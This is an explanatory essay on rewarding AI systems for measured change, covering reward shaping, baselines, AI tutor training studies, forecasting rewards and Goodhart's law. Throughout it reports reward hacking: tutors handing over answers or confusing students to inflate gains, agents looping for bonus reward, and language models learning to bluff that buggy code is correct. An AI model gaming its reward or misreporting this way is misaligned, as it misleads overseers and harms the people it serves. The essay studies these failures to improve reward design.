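$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma m_{t+1} - m_t\right) = \gamma^T m_T - m_0$$

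As T grows, the first term approaches zero, leaving −m_0. With γ = 0.9, the tutor receives rewards of 9.5, −10 and 13 for the student's three scores, then −7 for every step at 70. The discounted total is −40. It would also be −40 if the student had learned nothing and stayed at 40, because the tutor would then receive −4 at every step.

This formula is useful only when added to another reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let Φ be any function of the state, which they call a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for the real task. This is called potential-based shaping. The additions come to −Φ(s_0) for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. They also proved that no other added reward is sure to leave the best policies unchanged if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave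 (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that this remains true in many cases where the designer knows that some transitions are impossible.

Shaping can correct the tutor that has students set up equations and never solve them. If the potential is 10 while a correct equation is on the page and 0 otherwise, then with γ = 0.9, setting up the equation gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Abandoning it on the next step gives −10, or −9 after discounting, so the tutor gains nothing from the two steps together.

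The theorem also explains the result for plain changes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the shaping term into plain progress and a small payment that depends on the level. Rearranged, their equation reads

$$m(s') - m(s) = \left[\gamma m(s') - m(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\, m(s')$$

The bracketed part is a shaping term, which can't change the ranking of policies. The remaining term is a reward for the level, multiplied by 1 − γ.

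Training can go very differently under two rewards that have the same best policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of what each state is worth. Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good those estimates are. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on agents that crossed a small grid while seeing only the squares near them. In the task with lava, a potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, and theirs was negative everywhere else, so falling into lava halfway to the goal earned an immediate reward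 of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. The shaping rewards still add up to the same total over a whole episode, but an agent that has barely begun to learn can only use the immediate reward to guide it.

All these sums assume that m or Φ stays the same throughout. If the school switches to a harder test in March, the tutor loses reward for a drop that has nothing to do with teaching. Some systems deliberately revise their potentials during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists as an open question how fast potentials can be revised before learning becomes unstable.

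### Rewarding only the gains

For the cancellation to work, drops in the score must reduce the tutor's reward, even though this can seem unfair because students have bad days. If drops are ignored, scores of 40, 55, 50 and 70 earn 15 + 0 + 20 = 35, although the student has gained only 30 points. A tutor that moves a student back and forth between 40 and 55, perhaps by teaching a confusing method and then withdrawing it, earns 15 on every return to 55. With γ = 0.9, doing this forever is worth 15/(1 − 0.81), or about 79, while taking the student straight to a perfect 100 is worth only 60.

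Less extreme cases go wrong as well. In the table, both students end up at 70 and stay there, and γ is 0.9:

| What the tutor is rewarded for | Scores of 55, 50, then 70 | 70 on the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 667 | 700 |
| Plain change | 26.7 | 30 |
| γ × new score − old score | −40 | −40 |
| Gains only | 31.2 | 30 |

Only the last rule prefers the slower route with the setback.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal "but did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance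 under reward transformations*.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step toward the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can collect more than 100 by repeating this loop instead of reaching the goal. With a penalty of 3 for each step away from the goal, the same loop loses 2.

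Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that on any route that ends where it began, the gains equal half the total movement up and down. In their grid, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever is worth about 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. They trained 20 agents with a gains-only bonus, and none learned the task.

### A change compared with what?

The student's score can rise for reasons other than the tutor. Suppose ordinary school lessons would have raised it from 40 to 60. If she finishes at 70, the tutor's effect is 10 points, but a reward based on the change from 40 would credit the tutor with 30.

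When a tutor has one assigned student, this mistake doesn't distort what it learns. The tutor can't influence the 40 or the 60, so subtracting either one lowers every policy's total by the same amount. The baseline matters once the tutor can influence whom it teaches. If the baseline is the starting score, the tutor gets the most reward by choosing students who are about to improve on their own, such as one who scored 40 after a sleepless night. Similarly, a medical program could do well by treating colds, which clear up without treatment.

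A tutor may also be able to lower its own baseline. If the first test comes after the first lesson, the tutor can use that lesson to confuse the student. A student who would have scored 40 then scores 30, and a final score of 70 earns the tutor a reward of 40 instead of 30. If measurement starts before the lesson, the drop from 40 to 30 subtracts 10 from the reward, so the tutor gains nothing by confusing her.

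Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used baselines for a different purpose. They wanted agents to finish a task without needless damage, so they reduced the agent's reward according to how far the world had moved from a baseline state. In small grid worlds, two of the three baselines they tried caused new problems.

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt under two of the three distance measures. A tutor penalized for changes in the student's other marks could likewise gain by keeping her English from improving.

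The alternative is to compare with a world in which the agent never acted. The customer then eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another grid, the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the world where the agent did nothing, and an intact vase therefore counted as a departure from the baseline.

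The last baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each effect then counts once, when the agent causes it. With this baseline, the agent left the rescued vase alone. But comparing only the present moment would miss delayed effects. A vase just placed on the belt is still whole, and by the time it breaks, it breaks in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forward without further action and compare the outcomes. They had a perfect simulator for this, but nobody has one for a student.

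Carrying this last baseline over from penalties to rewards is risky. A tutor's reward would be the difference between the student's score after a lesson and the score she would have had without that lesson. If the tutor makes her so dependent on its hints that she scores 60 with the lesson and 45 without, it gets a reward of 15 for every lesson while her score never rises. The rewards don't cancel, because the 45 was never one of her actual scores. The same calculation would fairly measure a dialysis machine's value, since the patient really would decline without it and the machine didn't cause the illness. Krakovna and colleagues warn of a related problem with defining "doing nothing". If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

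### Noise

Subtracting one score from another combines the errors of both. If a student's scores scatter around her true level with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors on different tests are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7 points. A real gain of 2 points a month is therefore very hard to detect in one student. Averaging over 50 students reduces the error to about 1 point.

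Over a longer course, the errors cancel just as the scores do. A lucky result in March raises March's reward and lowers April's by the same amount. Without discounting, the total of twelve monthly rewards contains only the errors of the first and last tests, so its standard deviation is still about 7. If the twelve rewards had independent errors of that size, the total's standard deviation would be about 24.

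Rewarding only gains also removes this protection. If the student learns nothing and the errors follow a bell curve, the tutor still earns about 2.8 points per test on average, because lucky results are rewarded and unlucky ones aren't penalized. A tutor that can choose how often to test would earn more by testing every day.

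## What do systems learn when they are rewarded for a measured change?

Researchers have trained AI tutors on several measures of the same goal, helping students solve more problems than before. The tutors behaved differently because each measure offered a different easy way to score well.

### Retesting on the same problem

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to teach maths to a second language model. After each dialogue, the student model attempted the problem several times with the whole conversation in its context. The tutor's reward was based mainly on the share of correct attempts. This rewarded the student's final solve rate, not the change in it, but the tutor couldn't affect the starting rate, so rewarding the change would have given it the same incentive.

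The easiest way for the tutor to do well on this test is to state the answer and let the student copy it. To discourage that, other language models judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had helped as a good teacher would. If any of them found that it had failed on either count, its reward fell by a penalty λ. Suppose the student scores 45% after patient questioning and 95% after being told the answer. Stating the answer still gets the higher reward when λ = 0.25 (0.70 against 0.45), but not when λ = 0.75 (0.20 against 0.45).

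With no penalty, the student's solve rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues, three times as often as before training. With a penalty of λ = 1.5, the solve rate rose by 21.2 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 5.4% of dialogues. Tutors trained with low penalties also gave away answers piece by piece, through questions such as "2+3=?".

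The penalty works only as well as the judges do. When λ is above 1, a dialogue that the judges reject always earns a lower reward than one they accept, because the solve rate can't exceed 1. Yet at λ = 1.25 the tutor gave away the solution in 15.1% of dialogues, according to a judge from a different model family. The training judges had presumably missed many of these. A tutor trained on the judges' approval alone gave away only 3.4% of solutions, but its student improved by just 7.6 points. The untrained tutor's student improved by 11.3 points, partly because that tutor gave answers away.

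### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, redesigned the test so that telling the student an answer would do little to help it. Their student is tested on a problem it never discusses with the tutor, and it can't see the tutor's words during the test.

This required 8,671 pairs of problems. Another language model rewrote each problem with new numbers or a new story while keeping the solution method. In one pair, the tutor helps the student find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the student does the same for 34,034 on the test. The rewriting model then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Macina and colleagues kept the problem only if the model's answer matched the intended one. They also rejected variants the student could already solve more than 75% of the time, since these left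 little room to improve.

The reward divides a gain by the room for improvement, but it doesn't scale losses. A rise from 40% to 55% gives the tutor a reward of 0.25, while a fall from 40% to 25% gives it −0.15. A tutor that produces these two results equally often averages +0.05, although its students haven't improved on average. The reward therefore slightly favours teaching with erratic results, which is a mild version of the problem with rewarding only gains.

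Every dialogue must also pass two gates, which a third language model judges by majority vote. The tutor fails the first if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves the student only the arithmetic, even if it phrases the hint as a question. It fails the second if it says something false, leaves a student's mistake uncorrected, or dictates sentences for the student to repeat. Failing either gate replaces the whole reward with −0.2. A tutor that has confused its student badly enough to earn −0.3 would therefore do better to give away the answer and get −0.2, though Macina and colleagues don't report that any tutor learned to do this.

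Finally, the reward for a gain shrinks if the tutor writes too much. If every reply is 300 tokens long, twice the budget, the reward is halved. Long replies count for more in this calculation, so the tutor can't offset a long lecture by adding short filler replies.

### Why the tutor kept giving answers away

With a new problem on the test and the tutor's words hidden, giving away the solution to the old problem should gain the tutor nothing. Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with 4 billion parameters on the full recipe, then trained three more with one component removed from each:

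| Recipe | Student's gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to a human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible during the test | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the tutored problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% is unreliable because that tutor often ran out of space while reasoning and sent the student a blank message, which can't reveal anything.

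Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, but the students' gains with and without the gates are too close to tell apart. The habit of giving away solutions survived because of how the training algorithm works. It compares 16 dialogues about the same problem and makes the tutor more likely to repeat whatever earned more than the average. If telling and questioning both bring a gain of about 0.24, neither beats the average, so training doesn't favor either. The tutor therefore keeps the habits it started with, and language models start with a strong habit of answering questions. The gates discourage telling by lowering its reward from about 0.24 to −0.2.

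Giving the student the solution can still help it on the new problem if it copies the method into its own messages, which it can see during the test. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it. Others made only empty remarks while the student improved unaided, and they were credited with the improvement because the earlier test was the baseline. Two tutors from outside the experiment gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for the competent tutors.

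The measured gain hardly separates good tutors from bad ones, so the evidence that these tutors teach well is mostly closer to approval. The preferences in the table come from a model trained to score teaching quality. By its scores, the largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, beat the human teacher's reply 89% of the time on one set of dialogues. On another set, its rate fell slightly after training, from 84.3% to 82.3%.

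### Teaching that pays off after the test

The reward was not tied to any teaching technique, except that the gates forbid some, so changes in technique show what the measurement favoured. After training, the largest tutor asked the student to justify its reasoning in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%. This makes sense because the student can take only its own written reasoning into the test.

The same tutor stopped setting independent work. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help so that the student can manage the next problem alone, but the benefit appears over several problems. In training, each dialogue covered one problem and the test came straight afterwards. Independent work used up turns, and any benefit would have come too late to affect the reward. A longer course with a test at the end might have preserved it, although it would then have been harder to tell which lesson had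 helped. Encouragement also stayed rare, at about 2% of moves, since the reward provided no incentive for it.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used an even shorter horizon in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. They scored each possible tutor reply by the predicted chance that the student's next message would be correct. Easy questions would score well on that measure alone, so they gave equal weight to another language model's rating of the teaching. The predicted chance rose to 65%, compared with 45% for human tutors. But the same predictor produced both the training signal and this result, without using any real students' responses.

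All these students were simulated. In both experiments by the overlapping research groups, the student was the same language model with fixed parameters. It can't forget over a weekend or get discouraged, and it doesn't learn in the ordinary sense, because it keeps only text from a lesson. The comparison in the table also rests on one training run per recipe at a single model size. The large difference in giveaways shows fairly clearly that the gates reduce them, but the smaller differences might not recur.

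### Trials with real learners

A typical run by Macina and colleagues used 25,600 dialogues and took 10 to 12 hours. Real students can't supply data at that rate. *StudentBench* (2026) measured learning gains in 2,383 people and found AI tutoring equivalent to expert human tutoring on questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, but it used the gains to compare tutors, not to train them. Islam, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* that much of the earlier work learned teaching policies from fewer than 3,000 student records, and that the policies were sometimes ineffective. They add that letting a program learn by experimenting on students can be unethical.

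Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, did train a tutor on children's gains as the children used it. The children, roughly 9 to 12 years old, learned about volume through a story. A small neural network decided whether a companion character should give a hint, ask a guiding question, offer encouragement or just smile, and it updated its policy after every five children. Its reward had four parts:

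- 1 point for each of eight test items that the child got wrong before the lesson and right afterwards
- 0.1 for each reply that the child marked as helpful
- −0.013 for each hint
- −8 if the child quit

Ten clicks on "helpful" counted as much as one more correct answer, so the reward included some human approval as well as the measured change. The reward also ignored items that a child got right before the lesson and wrong after it, so a tutor could teach one item, confuse the child about another and still earn a point.

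On average, the 258 children with the trained tutor gained 0.85 points out of 8, and the 68 in a control group gained 0.43. The difference wasn't statistically significant, either in this study or in a second one that used a fixed version of the policy with a much smaller and more diverse group. In both studies, the children with the lowest starting scores benefited most. The control group had neither the story nor the companion, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that the reward was responsible.

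*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* reports a more favourable result. Its program chose which activities to assign to online learners and did better than two simpler strategies when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* describes that system's reward as based on the change in scores from before the course to after it.

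The largest gain on an independent exam comes from a trial in which the exam wasn't the reward. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, followed 770 high-school students in Taipei through a five-month Python course. All the students had the same kind of chatbot tutor, but an algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise for half of them. It estimated a student's mastery largely from how many serious attempts each problem took, then used a model of learning to plan the next exercises. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on a written exam taken without AI. The algorithm didn't use the exam in its planning, so coaching for the exam can't explain the result. Beginners gained about 0.22 standard deviations, while students with some experience gained almost nothing.

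None of these trials trained a language model to teach by rewarding it for real students' gains. Long-term evidence is scarce even for tutors trained in other ways. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors and found ten that measured human learning. Only one of those tested whether students remembered the material later or could apply it to something new.

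### Forecasts graded by events

A system can also earn reward from an outcome it cannot change. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). This reward discourages exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% loses 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% loses 0.30.

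Even so, one version of the model became very overconfident and put many of its forecasts at exactly 0% or 100%. The reward was sound, but the training algorithm divided the rewards for each question by their spread, so a rare, disastrous error was penalized much like an ordinary one. About 39% of this model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when Turtel and colleagues removed the division. The best version, which also trained on 100,000 synthetic questions, had an average Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the betting market 0.151.

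A forecaster can't easily change an election result, but it can cheat by memorising the answer or looking it up. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, because it memorised the outcomes when questions were repeated. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used training questions whose answers didn't exist yet when the system searched the web. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes filters that hid pages published after each question's cutoff date. Its forecaster learned to search 2.25 times per question instead of 3.8, while the match between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies improved by 30–40%.

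A single event is still a noisy way to grade a forecast, because a reckless guess can turn out right. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewards from outcomes alone may teach a model to fall back on how often similar events happen. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids the noise by rewarding agreement with the market price. But this again grades forecasts by a judgement made before the event, in this case the traders'. A forecast more accurate than the market's would lose reward for disagreeing with it.

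### When a bluff always pays

Macina and colleagues' tutor kept giving answers away because doing so earned about as much reward as teaching. If the easier behaviour earns more, training makes it more common. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked language models whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed, and it received a reward r only if a program confirmed the failure. A model that answered "correct" received a reward b without any check, since tests can't prove that a function is correct.

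When the function has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns the model a reward, b. If the model instead tries honestly to give a working example, it succeeds with probability p and earns r when it does, for an average reward of pr. It should therefore stay honest when pr is greater than b. One model's examples worked 73.5% of the time before training. With r = 1, an honest attempt would earn it 0.735 on average, so a guaranteed reward of 0.8 for bluffing should teach it to bluff.

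Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven settings, including code, logic puzzles and school maths, where answering "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed into almost always taking that reward. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 did, but a few just below 1 recovered because practice made the model's honest attempts more successful. To check this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers as often as the checker did at the start, whether or not the answers were right. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, all four runs with the checker recovered to 68–85% honest answers, while all four with the lottery collapsed.

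Raising the reward for finding bugs can make a model report bugs in correct programs. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy, because learning to say "buggy" about faulty programs made them say it about correct ones too. Starting with a high reward and cutting it once the model's attempts had improved worked better. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, while three runs trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

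A model that bluffs may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Before training a model, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity on the easier logic puzzles. After the model had learned to bluff, the classifier could still identify the correct answer from that activity.

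## Why does a measured quantity stop tracking the goal once it is optimised?

A rising test score is usually a good sign that a student has learned something, but it becomes a less reliable sign once designers train an AI tutor to raise it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control what happens. Most people now know this warning, called Goodhart's law, in a shorter form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

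A measured quantity can stop tracking the goal for quite different reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways a score can mislead

Regressional Goodhart occurs because high scores are partly due to luck. Suppose the tutor tries many kinds of lesson, whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test adds an independent error of the same size. If both follow bell curves, a lesson that scores 10 points above average is only about 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because the designer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. Discounting corrects the estimate, and it can change the choice between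 a lesson tried on two students and one tried on fifty. But if every lesson's score is equally noisy, the same lesson still ranks first and is still the best choice. This kind of luck therefore makes the chosen lesson less effective than its score suggested, but it doesn't make optimisation harmful.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which people observed it working. Among students who score between 30 and 70, a higher score may well mean a better grasp of algebra. Between 95 and 100, it may mostly mean speed and fewer slips, so a tutor that raises a student's score from 95 to 100 spends weeks on arithmetic drill. Instruments can also fail at extremes, as a wind gauge does in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply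 as the system is scaled up.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. The tutor might teach the student to rule out implausible answers in a multiple-choice test, which raises her score without improving her algebra. Reward models have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that has learned to reward length will train a language model to write longer answers that are no better.

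Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to kill. A tutor that passes the student answers during the test would also count. Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions depend on who acts, though, so changing the marks is a causal failure if the person in charge of the measure does it and an adversarial one if somebody working under the incentive does. A forum critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems right for reward design, where the worrying cases are those in which further optimisation does damage.

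### One hundred hours of lessons

A small calculation shows how the damage can happen without luck, cheating or any error in the test. The tutor has 100 hours. It spends x of them on skills in the test and y on skills the test leaves out, such as turning a real problem into an equation. Both kinds matter equally, and each brings diminishing returns, so the true value of the course is

$$\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 100$$

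The tutor's reward depends only on x.

| Hours on tested skills | Hours on other skills | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The reward goes up with every row. At x = 20, an extra hour on tested skills adds about 0.11 to the true value through those skills and takes away about 0.06 through other skills, so raising the reward also raises the true value. At x = 50 the two amounts are equal. After that, each extra hour loses more than it adds, and the last hour alone lowers the true value by 0.95, more than the tutor gained between x = 20 and x = 50. A designer who checked the results at 50 hours would have found that the reward worked. Rewarding the rise in x instead of its level makes no difference, because the same plan still earns the most.

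*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. In its model, the reward includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. People always prefer more of each attribute, but all the attributes draw on a shared limit, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. The paper's first theorem is that if a robot optimises such a reward until the world settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed capacity to raise a rewarded attribute, and earn more. The last row of the table shows this case.

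Their second theorem is that optimisation eventually pushes the true value below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the reward mentions, if two conditions hold. First, some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. Second, the set of possible worlds above any given value must be compact, which means roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In simple cases, the second condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns and costs don't shrink towards zero.

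The 100-hour course fails the first condition. Its true value can't drop below 10, because the worst the tutor can do to the other skills is ignore them. Replacing the square roots with logarithms would describe something people can't do without, such as sleep. The best split is still 50 and 50, with a value of 7.8, but the value falls to zero when y is 36 seconds, to −4.6 when y is a hundredth of that, and without limit as y approaches zero.

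The theorem doesn't specify when the decline starts, which could be after years of real benefit. It also assumes that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others, which is often untrue of skills. A student who gets better at solving equations may also get better at setting them up, in which case a tutor would gain nothing by letting the untested skill decay.

Relaxing the assumptions changes the result. If the robot can't affect the unmentioned attributes, all its gains are real. Alternatively, a person can keep changing the reward to cover whatever is currently worth most at the margin. For the tutor, this means rewarding x only up to 50 hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. But the person has to notice that the untested skills have become the scarce ones.

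### Proxies that can't be hacked

A designer might hope to find a proxy so good that nobody needs to watch it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

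where J is the expected return. In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like progress and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the robot never gains by doing something worse. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' importance can also be safe or hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks a clean attic and bedroom above a clean kitchen, even though the two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

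This robot has only eight policies to choose from, but most learning systems can also randomise and adjust their probabilities by any small amount. For such systems, Skalse and colleagues proved that the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from useless ones that rate every policy the same. This is because expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If policies are points on a map, each reward therefore forms an even slope. Unless the proxy's slope rises in the same direction as the true reward's, some small step goes up the first and down the second. The argument works on any patch of the map, so it doesn't help to consider only policies that already do well.

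If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, say a dozen fixed lesson plans, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward exists unless the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found this exception, which the original theorem missed. It also extended the impossibility result to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, such as tutors trained on imperfect simulations of students. Such an agent can prefer the worse of two policies even if its reward is exactly right, and limiting it to a finite list doesn't guarantee that this can be avoided.

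Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reward for clean dishes as hackable because a dishwashing robot could in principle leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, which has far greater true value, even though no training run would ever produce that policy. Hackability shows that some change of policy would raise the reward but lower the true value, not that training will make that change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a narrower guarantee that covers only two policies, a reference policy and the best one under the repaired reward.

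Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt provided earlier evidence on how often learning takes such a step. In 2022 they trained agents on faulty rewards they had built by hand. Some of the rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, as a tutor's reward would if it counted speed above accuracy. Others substituted a different concept, as if the tutor were rewarded for hours of practice instead of knowledge. Still others measured the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, as if only one week's homework counted. According to Skalse and colleagues, five of the nine settings produced reward hacking. Sometimes the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed.

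### When to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for this rise and fall in the true reward in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew a true reward at random, mixed in increasing amounts of another random reward to make a series of proxies, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward eventually fell below an earlier peak. This figure counts drops of any size and concerns random rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed reward would fail.

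Their explanation of the drop is more useful. The visit frequencies an agent can achieve form a many-sided solid, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, both improve at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to follow that face, which can turn it away from the true reward. Similarly, a tutor's first gains might come from using wasted time. Once that time is used up, extra drill has to displace something else.

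The path bends further from the proxy's direction at each face and never bends back, so the designer can use a stopping rule. If the true reward is known to be within an angle θ of the proxy, any step less than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction increases the true reward. With θ = 30°, the designer stops training when the path has turned 60° away. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping then avoids the drop in true reward, although it may sacrifice some progress if the true reward is closer to the proxy than θ.

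Someone still has to supply θ, and in the discussion under the forum version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a member of the team conceded that many of the numbers are "quite hard to approximate". Two rewards can also look similar on the behaviour people have seen but be far apart by this measure.

### Staying near behaviour that people have seen

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from that observed behaviour. Designers usually pick a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary circumstances, so the paper requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the situations that some reference policy encounters. For the tutor, the reference policy might be the way human tutors normally teach. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy earns.

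One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when everyone drives normally. Cars trained to maximise it learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation under normal driving didn't reveal the problem.

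The remedy is to penalise the new policy for visiting situations that are rare under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure by the χ² divergence. Take each situation the new policy meets, ask how many times more common it is than under the reference policy, average the answers and subtract 1. Let g be the gain in proxy reward, counted in standard deviations under the reference policy. The gain in true reward, counted the same way, is then at least

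$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose r is 0.8 and the tutor gains one standard deviation on the test. If the tutor's situations are on average three times as common as before, χ² is 2 and the true gain is at least 0.19. If they are six times as common, χ² is 5 and the lower bound is −0.43, so the student may be worse off.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried the penalty in five environments. The table gives the true reward in four of them. Higher is better, and the rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

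| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

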